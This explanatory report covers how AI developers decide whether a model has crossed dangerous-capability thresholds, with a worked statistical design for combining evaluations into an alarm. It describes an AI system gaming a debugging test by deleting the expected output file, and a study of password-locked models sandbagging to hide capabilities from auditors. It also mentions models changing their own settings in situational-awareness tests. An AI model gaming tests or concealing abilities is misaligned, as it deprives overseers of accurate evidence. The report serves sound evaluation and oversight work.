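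Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one task, speeding up a program that fine-tunes a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution cut it to 94. Google DeepMind describes this as double the human baseline. The alarm did not fire because the model's average was still below the alert threshold.

If the double result means a score of 2, and the company used the same five tasks as before, the other four averaged about 1.09. A rule that triggers when any task reaches twice the human score would have raised the alarm. An alarm leads first to a closer assessment, so a false one would have taken some expert time, and the company could still have released the model if the assessment was reassuring.

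There is a good case for averaging here because one of the company's two CCLs for AI research requires a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at a comparable cost. Such a team has to choose questions, design experiments and interpret failures as well as make programs faster, so one excellent optimisation result is weak evidence that a model can do all of this work.

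An average may be too lenient a test of full automation. A model that scored 3 on two tasks and 0 on the other three would average 1.2, although it could not do most of the work. A rule based on the lowest scores would fit the definition better, but it would probably trigger the alarm later.

A model reaches the other CCL, for acceleration, when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The case for averaging is weaker here, because a model that was exceptional at one widely used task, such as making training programs more efficient, might speed up a whole company's research. Google DeepMind argued that a model with low RE-Bench scores was unlikely to accelerate progress, because RE-Bench covers only a small part of what researchers do. That argument is less reassuring for a model that averages 1.27 times the human solution's score. Version 3.1 of the framework also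 allows the company to use evidence of how much its own research has sped up.

The choice of scale also affects the result. The model's program was twice as fast as the human one but saved only 1.23 times as many seconds (253 against 206). Using 1.23 instead of 2 for this task would lower a five-task average by 0.15.

The misalignment test results were similarly mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model had solved consistently. In one, the model must notice that its settings limit the length of its answers and change those settings. Its results on the other tests were inconsistent, so the alarm did not fire. Google DeepMind argues that severe harm would require both situational awareness and stealth as good as that of the most skilled people. If so, strong results on awareness alone should not set off the alarm.

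### How OpenAI decides that a model is High or Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each has a High level, at which a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical level, at which it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

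| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives meaningful help to novices making known threats | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting important flaws | Develops exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided, or devises and carries out new attacks from a high-level goal |

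Several of these definitions contain an "or", so a model needs to meet only one of the conditions. A model that is exceptional at finding flaws, for example, meets the definition even if it cannot plan an attack. OpenAI has in effect included the any-one rule in its description of the danger.

OpenAI applies a looser rule to test results. It first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" set in advance. Staff compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the level, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. It bases its finding on all the evidence taken together, including how reliable the tests are. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight.

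If no score crosses its indicative threshold, the group may clear the model without further work, but if one does, the group still has to decide what that score means. The procedure does not specify how many scores must cross, so nobody can classify it as an any-one or k-of-n rule, or calculate its error rates from those of the individual tests.

OpenAI's alarm could miss a specialised capability in two ways. Because biological threats are potentially more severe than chemical ones, OpenAI prioritises biological tests and uses them as the indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. A model that was dangerous only in chemistry might not raise those scores. OpenAI also says that a model it fine-tunes from one below the High level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. Fine-tuning on specialised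 data can make a model dangerous in a single domain, so this exception depends on someone recognising the risk before the tests.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic objects that the framework barely describes the tests and "isn't much of a commitment". The critic was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity, and noted that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. In OpenAI's defence, a framework that fixed every test in April 2025 would have needed frequent revision, and the company publishes test results when it releases a model.

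Astra, released as GPT-6 Astra, was a hard test of the procedure. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that recent tests and expert assessments meant it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It tightened security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

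The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) came in stages, and by 1 September the company had decided that Astra was its first Critical model.

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws.
- OpenAI was concerned that the test material had leaked into the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.
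- In assessments led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

The later evidence addresses weaknesses in the first score. Testing on newer flaws reduces the risk of leaked answers, and the expert assessments cover unknown flaws, which the Critical definition requires. OpenAI used redundant indicators sensibly, because it looked for confirmation within hacking rather than in another domain.

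OpenAI's response was more open to dispute. Its framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, then concluded that its new protections were sufficient. It released the model on 3 September, two days after announcing the Critical designation, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Much of the preparation had taken place since 7 August, so the short gap does not show that the company rushed. But OpenAI decided both that the alarm was real and that its own safeguards were adequate.

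OpenAI (2026) described the framework in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By 18 August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In September, OpenAI still applied the Critical conditions from the 2025 text to Astra. Constantin also reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, one of the few published figures for the resources needed to respond to an alarm.

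### What "cannot rule out" does to the burden of proof

Developers can wait to respond until they have shown that a capability is present, or they can respond whenever they cannot rule it out. Google DeepMind takes the second approach for its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). If the evidence does not rule out that a model has reached one, the company labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. OpenAI did something similar when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. As a precaution, it treated the model as High in cybersecurity, which it had not done with any earlier model.

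The two standards can lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a new model has a capability, and they test it with an indicator that has a 5% false-alarm rate. They consider the capability "ruled out" if its probability is below 5% and "shown" if it is above 95%.

| Hit rate of the indicator | Probability if it fires | Probability if it does not fire |
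|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86% | 12% |
| 90% | 89% | 4.3% |
| 99% | 89% | 0.4% |

None of these indicators can prove that the model has the capability, so if the company required proof, it would never respond on this evidence. Under the precautionary standard, it responds whenever the indicator fires. With the 70% indicator, it also responds when the indicator does not fire, because a 12% probability is too high to rule the capability out.

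The precautionary standard therefore gives developers a reason to improve their tests. A weak test makes release easier if a company must prove danger before acting, but if the company must rule danger out, a weak test means it has to apply safeguards. For a safe model, a better hit rate is the most direct way to avoid those safeguards, as the difference between 12% and 4.3% shows.

OpenAI's assumptions about testing make it even harder to rule out a capability. OpenAI treats each round of test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. If a model might be deliberately underperforming, OpenAI plans to either use a test method that overcomes this or rely on a conservative upper estimate of the model's true score. Both policies guard against causes that lower many scores at once.

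However, outsiders cannot tell from "cannot rule out" how likely the danger is. In the example, models at 6% and at 94% would get the same label. Neither company's framework gives a probability at which it considers a capability ruled out, so two committees could apply the same words very differently. The label can also make it hard to learn from alarms, because nobody can count an alarm as true or false if the company never settles whether the capability was present. Google DeepMind settled this for Deep Think, and OpenAI settled it for Astra within four weeks, with opposite results.

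### When the tests saturate

A saturated test cannot rule out a dangerous capability, because safe and dangerous models both get high scores. Anthropic had used thresholds on individual tests to rule capabilities out, treating a low score as evidence of safety. It then reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated tests of this kind, and under its 2026 policy it relies on an overall judgement.

The rule for combining tests like these depends on whether one low score is enough to clear the model. It is enough if each test measures a skill that an attacker cannot do without, and the alarm then fires only when all the scores are high (an n-of-n rule). If each test instead measures a skill that would be dangerous by itself, one high score is enough to set off the alarm (an any-one rule). A single saturated test therefore keeps an any-one alarm on, whereas under an n-of-n rule a low score on any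 of the remaining tests can still clear the model.

Google DeepMind's multiple-choice biology questions belong with the first group. The company regards the information in them as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm, so a low score is reassuring. Because a high score is inconclusive, the company follows it with open-ended questions, expert testing and laboratory trials.

Developers have also replaced saturated tests. Google DeepMind built its 13 simulated attacks because it expected the older hacking challenges to become inadequate, and OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with newer flaws. New tests make it somewhat easier to tell models apart again, but they lack a record of earlier models' scores, which makes it harder to decide where to set the threshold.

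OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes basing shared industry thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Unlike a test with a maximum score, perplexity can keep improving well after a model has passed most exams.

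Perplexity is an average over text, so a capability in one domain has little effect on it. It is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct word. Suppose 1% of the text concerns biology, and specialised training halves the model's perplexity on that part alone. The overall perplexity falls by only 0.7%. Overall perplexity may be a useful indicator of general progress, but an alarm for specialised capabilities would have to use other evaluations.

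### Expert judgement or a fixed rule

Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", because the science of assessing AI risk is still developing. In the cases above, experts examined Gemini 3 Pro's two shortcuts instead of automatically accepting or rejecting them, and OpenAI questioned a perfect score that might have come from leaked material. A fixed rule would have counted both results unchanged unless its designer had foreseen those faults.

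The drawback is that nobody knows how often the experts are wrong. The single indicator described earlier gave 495 false alarms and 70 true ones in 10,000 tests. If experts dismiss 80% of the false alarms, they prevent 396 unnecessary responses, but they may also dismiss some of the true alarms. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the review does more harm than good once experts dismiss more than about 5.7% of the true alarms.

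A company would need about 52 true alarms with no wrong dismissals to show, with 95% confidence, that its experts are below that rate. No developer has nearly that many confirmed cases. A fixed rule's error rates are also uncertain, because they depend on the uncertain error rates of its indicators. But the company can run the rule on past results, vary its assumptions and see what changes.

Commercial pressure can also influence judgement. The people who interpret the results work for the company that wants to release the model, and OpenAI's leadership can overrule its advisory group. OpenAI says its pause in training and evaluation in September 2026 came at "a real competitive cost", and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. Both companies' frameworks let them take rivals' models into account when they decide which safeguards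 are enough. OpenAI would reduce its safeguards only if it announced the change, found no meaningful increase in overall risk and remained more protective than the rival.

None of this proves that a launch date has changed a finding. OpenAI called Astra Critical even though doing so hurt the company, and Google DeepMind kept safeguards on models it had found to be below the CCL. These decisions suggest that the people involved do not always choose the convenient answer. But they are weak evidence about borderline cases, where the experts could defend either answer and outsiders would be least likely to notice a bias.

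A fixed rule is open to the same pressure, because a company can change what goes into it. Giving a model 10 attempts instead of 200 can turn a solved challenge into an unsolved one, and replacing a test or redefining the danger can move the threshold without changing the rule's wording. But if a company published its threshold, the number of attempts and the list of challenges before testing, anyone could see whether solving 11 out of 12 challenges should have set off the alarm. To check a decision made by weighing all the evidence together, an outsider would have to see the same evidence and repeat the assessment.

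## A worked design for an AI capability alarm

Suppose a developer wants one alarm covering biology, hacking, AI research and manipulation, which are close to the domains in Google DeepMind's current framework. The developer has four indicators for each domain, sixteen in all.

| Domain | Four indicators |
|---|---|
| Biology | Knowledge questions, repairing failed protocols, planning DNA cloning, interpreting results |
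| Cyber | Finding flaws, writing exploits, moving through a network, avoiding detection |
| AI research | Speeding up training code, reproducing published results, designing experiments, diagnosing failed runs |
| Manipulation | Changing beliefs, changing behaviour, keeping up a false identity, tailoring messages |

Each indicator has a 70% hit rate for a capability in its own domain and a 5% false-alarm rate, which also applies when the capability is in another domain. These inputs are illustrative and do not describe any real test. The calculations first assume that errors are independent and that all four indicators in one domain can detect the capability.

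### Three rules for sixteen indicators

The any-one rule gives a false alarm on 56% of safe models, because the probability that all sixteen indicators stay silent is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. It misses a dangerous biology model only if all four biology indicators fail to fire and none of the other twelve fires by mistake, which has a probability of 0.3⁴ × 0.95¹², or 0.4%.

A flat 3-of-16 rule triggers the alarm when any three indicators fire, regardless of domain. By the binomial formula, this happens for 4.3% of safe models. But for a model that is dangerous only in biology, three or more of the four biology indicators fire just 65% of the time, and false firings in other domains raise the detection rate to only 78%.

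The grouped rule takes a 2-of-4 vote within each domain, then applies the any-one rule to the four results. A domain with no dangerous capability gets two or more false firings 1.4% of the time, so with four such domains the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.986⁴, or 5.5%. When the biology capability is present, the biology vote passes 91.6% of the time, and false alarms in the other three domains raise the total chance of an alarm to 92.0%.

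| Rule | Detects the capability | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any-one of 16 | 99.6% | 56% |
| Flat 3-of-16 | 78% | 4.3% |
| 2-of-4 in a domain, then any domain | 92% | 5.5% |

At a base rate of 1%, the grouped rule has the lowest expected loss of the three if a miss is between about 9 and 660 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range the flat rule's expected loss is slightly lower, and above it the any-one rule's is. If errors are independent, a developer that uses the grouped rule to test a safe model four times a year has a 20% chance of at least one false alarm in the year.

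### Why grouping helps

A flat 2-of-16 rule requires as many votes as the grouped rule, but its false-alarm rate is higher, at 18.9%, because more pairs of indicators can set off the alarm. Sixteen indicators form 120 pairs, and any of them can trigger the flat rule. Only the 24 pairs within a single domain can trigger the grouped rule.

Ignoring pairs of firings from different domains loses very little. If a model is dangerous only in biology, any manipulation firing is a false positive. The flat 2-of-16 rule detects 95% of these models and the grouped rule detects 92%, but the extra three percentage points come from pairs that include a false positive.

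Grouping can miss a danger that spans several domains. Suppose a model becomes very good at long tasks, and this raises one indicator in each of the four domains. The flat 3-of-16 rule still detects it 78% of the time, because it counts indicators from any domain, but the grouped rule's detection rate falls to 35%. A developer worried about this could put the four affected indicators in a fifth, overlapping group with its own 2-of-4 vote. That vote alone would catch 92% of such models and add at most 1.4 percentage points to the false-alarm rate.

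In the ideal case, where scores follow a bell curve, averaging the four scores within each domain would detect 98% at the same false-alarm rate, which is even better than voting. The design uses votes because they don't require a common scale, and because a reviewer can see at once which two tests fired.

### When the tests in one domain fail together

The next table applies the beta-factor model to the four biology tests. It counts only alarms from the affected domain, since an accidental cyber alarm would send reviewers to the wrong domain.

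| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | At least one biology test fires | At least two fire |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.2% | 91.6% |
| 10% | 96.4% | 90.4% |
| 20% | 93.6% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 84.9% | 83.4% |

As β rises, the vote's detection rate falls less than the any-one rule's. When half of all misses have a common cause, the two rules detect almost the same number of dangerous models, so the any-one rule's many false alarms bring almost no benefit. False firings within a domain can also share a cause, and if 10% of them do, the grouped rule's false-alarm rate rises from 5.5% to 6.4%.

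Once a shared failure has happened, detection is much worse than these averages. If the developer gives all four biology tests too little compute for any of them to fire, the grouped rule sounds an alarm for only 4% of the dangerous models. The any-one rule sounds an alarm for 46%, but all of those are false alarms from tests in other domains.

The obvious remedy is to run some of the tests with a different set-up. At least two need one, because a 2-of-4 vote needs two tests that still work when the shared set-up fails. If two of the four have their own software and budget, the vote can still succeed 49% of the time in that case.

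### A capability that only one test detects

Tests within one domain can also measure different skills, so the table below repeats the calculation for a capability that only some of the four indicators can detect. The last column adds a single-score override.

| Indicators that can detect it | Any-one of 16 | Flat 3-of-16 | Grouped | Grouped with override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.6% | 78% | 92% | 94% |
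| 3 | 98.6% | 58% | 80% | 85% |
| 2 | 95.6% | 32% | 55% | 66% |
| 1 | 86% | 13% | 14% | 32% |
| False-alarm rate | 56% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 7.3% |

With only one useful indicator, the grouped rule is hardly better than the flat one, because the problem that grouping solved between domains recurs within a single domain.

The override sounds the alarm if any one score is at least 3 standard deviations above the average for safe models, compared with 1.64 for an ordinary vote. It raises detection of the narrowest capability from 14% to 32%. This is still poor because the example capability raises a score by only 2.17 standard deviations. If it raised the score by 4, the override would increase detection from 18% to 87%. An override therefore helps detect a capability that produces an extreme score on one test, but it is a weak substitute for a second test of the same skill, which raises detection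 from 14% to 55% without any override.

Whether to add the override depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In 10,000 tests with 100 dangerous models, the override causes about 175 more false alarms. If only one indicator can detect each dangerous capability, it catches about 18 more dangerous models, so it is worth adding if a miss is at least 10 times as bad as a false alarm. If all four indicators can detect every capability, it catches only about two more, and a miss has to be at least 80 times as bad.

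A designer should add the override wherever a group contains a test with no close partner. The case for adding it is weaker if the test's questions have been published, because an extreme score is then quite likely to come from a leak. An AI system can also get an extreme score by exploiting how a test is scored. Gekker and colleagues mention a system taking a debugging test that had to produce output identical to a file, so it deleted the file, returned nothing and got a nearly perfect score. Someone should read the record of the attempt before treating an extreme score as evidence.

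### Adding a second stage

In this design, the first alarm only opens an investigation of the domain that triggered it, using tests of a different kind. Suppose the investigation has a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, and that its errors are independent of the first stage's. Confirmed false alarms then fall to 5.5% × 10%, or about 0.5% of safe models, and detection falls to 92% × 90%, or about 83%.

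The results for 10,000 models at a base rate of 1%, without the override, are as follows.

| Result | Dangerous | Safe | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm fires | 92 | 544 | 14% |
| Investigation confirms it | 83 | 54 | 60% |
| Investigation does not confirm it | 9 | 489 | 1.8% |
| No first alarm | 8 | 9,356 | 0.09% |

With the invented costs used earlier, extra testing was justified when the probability exceeded 2.5%, and withholding a model was justified when it exceeded 20%. By those thresholds, the first alarm justifies an investigation but not withholding the model, and a confirmed alarm justifies withholding it.

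A model that sets off the alarm and then passes the investigation still has a 1.8% probability of being dangerous, which is higher than the 1% before any testing and about 20 times that of a model that never set off the alarm. A developer that records both models as "passed" loses this information. It could instead monitor the model that set off the alarm more closely, or test it again sooner.

The gain is smaller if the investigation is similar enough to the first stage to repeat its errors. If half of the false alarms come from causes that would also produce a false positive in the investigation, such as reused questions, the confirmed false-alarm rate is 3.0% instead of 0.5%. Investigators who know the first result may also expect to confirm it, so where possible, the people who grade the follow-up should not know which models set off the alarm.

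In biology, the follow-up could measure whether people do better laboratory work with the model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of this kind, run because there was little evidence on whether strong benchmark scores translate into better human performance in physical laboratories. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and they either had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks. The researchers registered their statistical plan before seeing who had used AI. Such a trial measures something much closer to the danger than a question set does, but it is slow. This one tested models from mid-2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, so a release committee could not wait for a similar trial on every alarm.

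In hacking, the follow-up can simulate an entire attack. Gekker and colleagues suggest scoring completion of the whole task if the concern is a model acting alone. They prefer the average success rate on the separate steps if the concern is a model helping a human attacker.

### What to do while the investigation runs

The developer can apply temporary safeguards as soon as the first alarm fires or wait for confirmation. During the investigation, waiting leaves 92 dangerous models without those safeguards, while acting immediately burdens 544 safe models with them. That is about six safe models for each dangerous one, so temporary safeguards are worthwhile if a day of running a dangerous model without them is more than about six times as bad as a day of unnecessary safeguards.

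That ratio depends on the base rate. If 0.1% of models were dangerous instead of 1%, the alarm would flag about 60 safe models for each dangerous one. Even then, measures such as restricting network access may be minor enough to apply immediately, while a complete halt to development may be too disruptive.

OpenAI began restricting Astra's network and tool access, isolating its test environments and strengthening the protection of its weights while the evidence was still preliminary. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, Astra, which turned out to meet the company's Critical definition, would have been in use internally for another 25 days without these controls.

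In the same case, OpenAI expected its safeguards at launch to hinder legitimate users more than it ultimately intended, and planned to adjust them later. Adjusting later is reasonable for safeguards a developer can relax, but not for an irreversible step such as publishing the weights, which should wait until the investigation is over.

Temporary safeguards also give the developer a reason to investigate quickly, because the model stays restricted until the investigation ends. A developer that waits for confirmation before restricting the model gains from a slow investigation, since the model stays in use without restrictions, and a deadline helps with this. Restricting the model first also gives the developer a reason to accept a reassuring answer too easily, so it helps to have someone outside the product team sign off the result.

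### Estimating the inputs without past disasters

Without real disasters to measure a hit rate from, the estimates have to come from people's judgement and from models whose capabilities are known in some other way.

Running the indicators on models known to lack the capability gives a direct estimate of the false-alarm rate. If none of n independent models sets off an indicator, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 1 − α^(1/n) at a confidence level of 1 − α. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for side effects in small medical trials. At 95% confidence, it takes 59 models without a false alarm to show that the rate is no higher than 5%. The binomial formula gives the number of models needed if there are one or two false alarms.

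| False alarms observed | Safe models needed to bound the rate at 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |

This is a demanding test. An indicator with a true false-alarm rate of exactly 5% would give about three false alarms in 59 models and have only a 5% chance of giving none. To have an 80% chance of passing with no false alarms, its true rate would have to be about 0.4%. Carter and Woolson warn that, with few cases, seeing no bad events is weak evidence that they are rare, and this also applies to AI.

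The same 59 models can be used to test all sixteen indicators. Running the whole alarm on them also measures its false-alarm rate directly, including the effect of any shared causes. Checking the two-stage rate of 0.55% in the same way would take 545 safe models, so that figure will remain a calculation for a long time. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, so ten versions of one model do not count as ten cases.

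Old or small models are easy to find, but they differ from the safe models that matter, which are strong at nearly everything except the dangerous capability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made more informative safe models by training language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models lacked that knowledge but performed as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects, and later training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material largely failed to restore it.

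Models like these can reveal an indicator that fires for the wrong reason. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, a widely used set of four-option questions about hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%. They therefore discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. But their filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, are far weaker than the newest systems, and the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A filtered model is therefore a valid safe case for a test of what a model knows, but may not be one for a test that allows web searches.

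The label "safe" is uncertain. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) explains that it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because an untried prompt might bring it out.

**Models known to have the capability.** The same formula works for misses. If nine dangerous models all set off an indicator, we can be 95% confident that its hit rate is at least 70%. Few developers have nine such models, and the ones they have may be too easy to detect, since experts are most likely to confirm a capability when it is far above the threshold. An indicator that fires for all of them could still miss a model that has only just become dangerous.

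**Hidden capabilities planted as test cases.** Researchers can create a test case by hiding a harmless skill in a model as a substitute for a dangerous one. They train a "password-locked" model to perform well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. The evaluators do not get the password, but the researchers can use it afterwards to confirm what the model could do all along.

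*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams over sandbagging, which means concealing a capability during a test. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged on some tests and three benign ones with distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when given a password, and no benign model could have lost more than 5 points. The other team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without training the models.

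They classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly labeled all three benign models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed, but still got only two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes also improved benign models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

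That side effect matters as much for the alarm as the success does. If a developer adds this kind of training to its tests, safe models may score higher too, and the old thresholds would then produce more false alarms. The developer therefore has to rerun the safe models with the same training and set the thresholds again.

Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including those from a trial game, and a single team of evaluators are too few to estimate detection rates. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms without having been made to. Planted cases are best for finding out whether a method can fail, and they show little about how often real models hide capabilities.

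**Repeated runs.** Running one test many times on the same model measures how much luck affects the result, which shows whether requiring a second firing would reduce false alarms. If an indicator fires at random in 5% of runs on any safe model, requiring it to fire again on a rerun cuts the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25%. If it fires every time on 5% of safe models, perhaps because those models have seen the questions, the rate stays at 5%. Gekker and colleagues note that details such as code style or irrelevant information can change a model's success rate considerably, so the reruns should vary these details.

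**Expert estimates.** No test exists for some inputs, such as the base rate, the share of failures with a common cause and the chance that a capability will show on only one indicator. Experts can give ranges for these, but nobody can check their accuracy without a record of past cases. Comparisons are probably safer than absolute numbers. Bova and colleagues think we can learn something even from evidence that shows only which levels of danger the tests cover better. An expert who cannot say whether a biology test has a 60% or an 80% hit rate may still know which of the four would fire first.

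The designer should then run the ranges through the calculation.

| Input | Range | Result for the grouped rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate of each indicator | 50% to 85% | Detection of 70% to 99% |
| False-alarm rate of each indicator | 2% to 10% | False-alarm rate of 0.9% to 19% |

The grouped rule's false-alarm rate grows roughly with the square of the indicators' false-alarm rate, because a false alarm requires two errors in the same domain. The indicators' false-alarm rate is also the easiest input to measure, since safe models are plentiful. A developer with a limited validation budget should measure it first, and treat the rule's detection rate as a rough figure until there are more known dangerous cases.

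### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer not involved in the tests can check an alarm like this one by looking for signs of failure in its records. Some of these signs need interpretation. For example, there can be good reasons to move a threshold after a model has crossed it, as Google DeepMind allows, but it is a bad sign if nobody recorded the reasons.

The item on saturated tests follows Gekker and colleagues' advice that designers estimate in advance how long a set of tests will stay useful, so that a replacement is ready in time.

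| Item to check | Visible sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Definition of the danger | Two experts read the same results and disagree about whether the model crossed the threshold |
| Coverage | A domain has no results for this model, or the records count a test that did not run as "below threshold" |
| Grouping | The alarm needs votes from two different domains for a danger that can appear in one |
| Isolated tests | A test measures a skill that no other test in its group covers, and it has no override |
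| Thresholds | Someone moved a threshold after a model crossed it, without recording a reason |
| Saturated tests | The last several models all scored near the maximum, and nobody has replaced the test or set a date for doing so |
| Shared set-up | All four tests in a domain used the same software, computing budget and grader |
| Changed methods | The developer now draws out more of a model's ability than when it set the thresholds, but has not rerun the safe models |
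| Error rates | The documents give a false-alarm rate without the number of safe models behind it |
| Second stage | The investigation reuses questions from the first stage, or has no deadline |
| Temporary safeguards | A model under investigation has the same access as before the alarm, and nobody has signed for that decision |
| Unconfirmed alarms | The records list a model that passed only on investigation in the same way as one that never set off the alarm |
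| Response | The alarm has no stated action, or no named person who must take it |
| Search for misses | No model that passed the first stage has ever had the second-stage tests |
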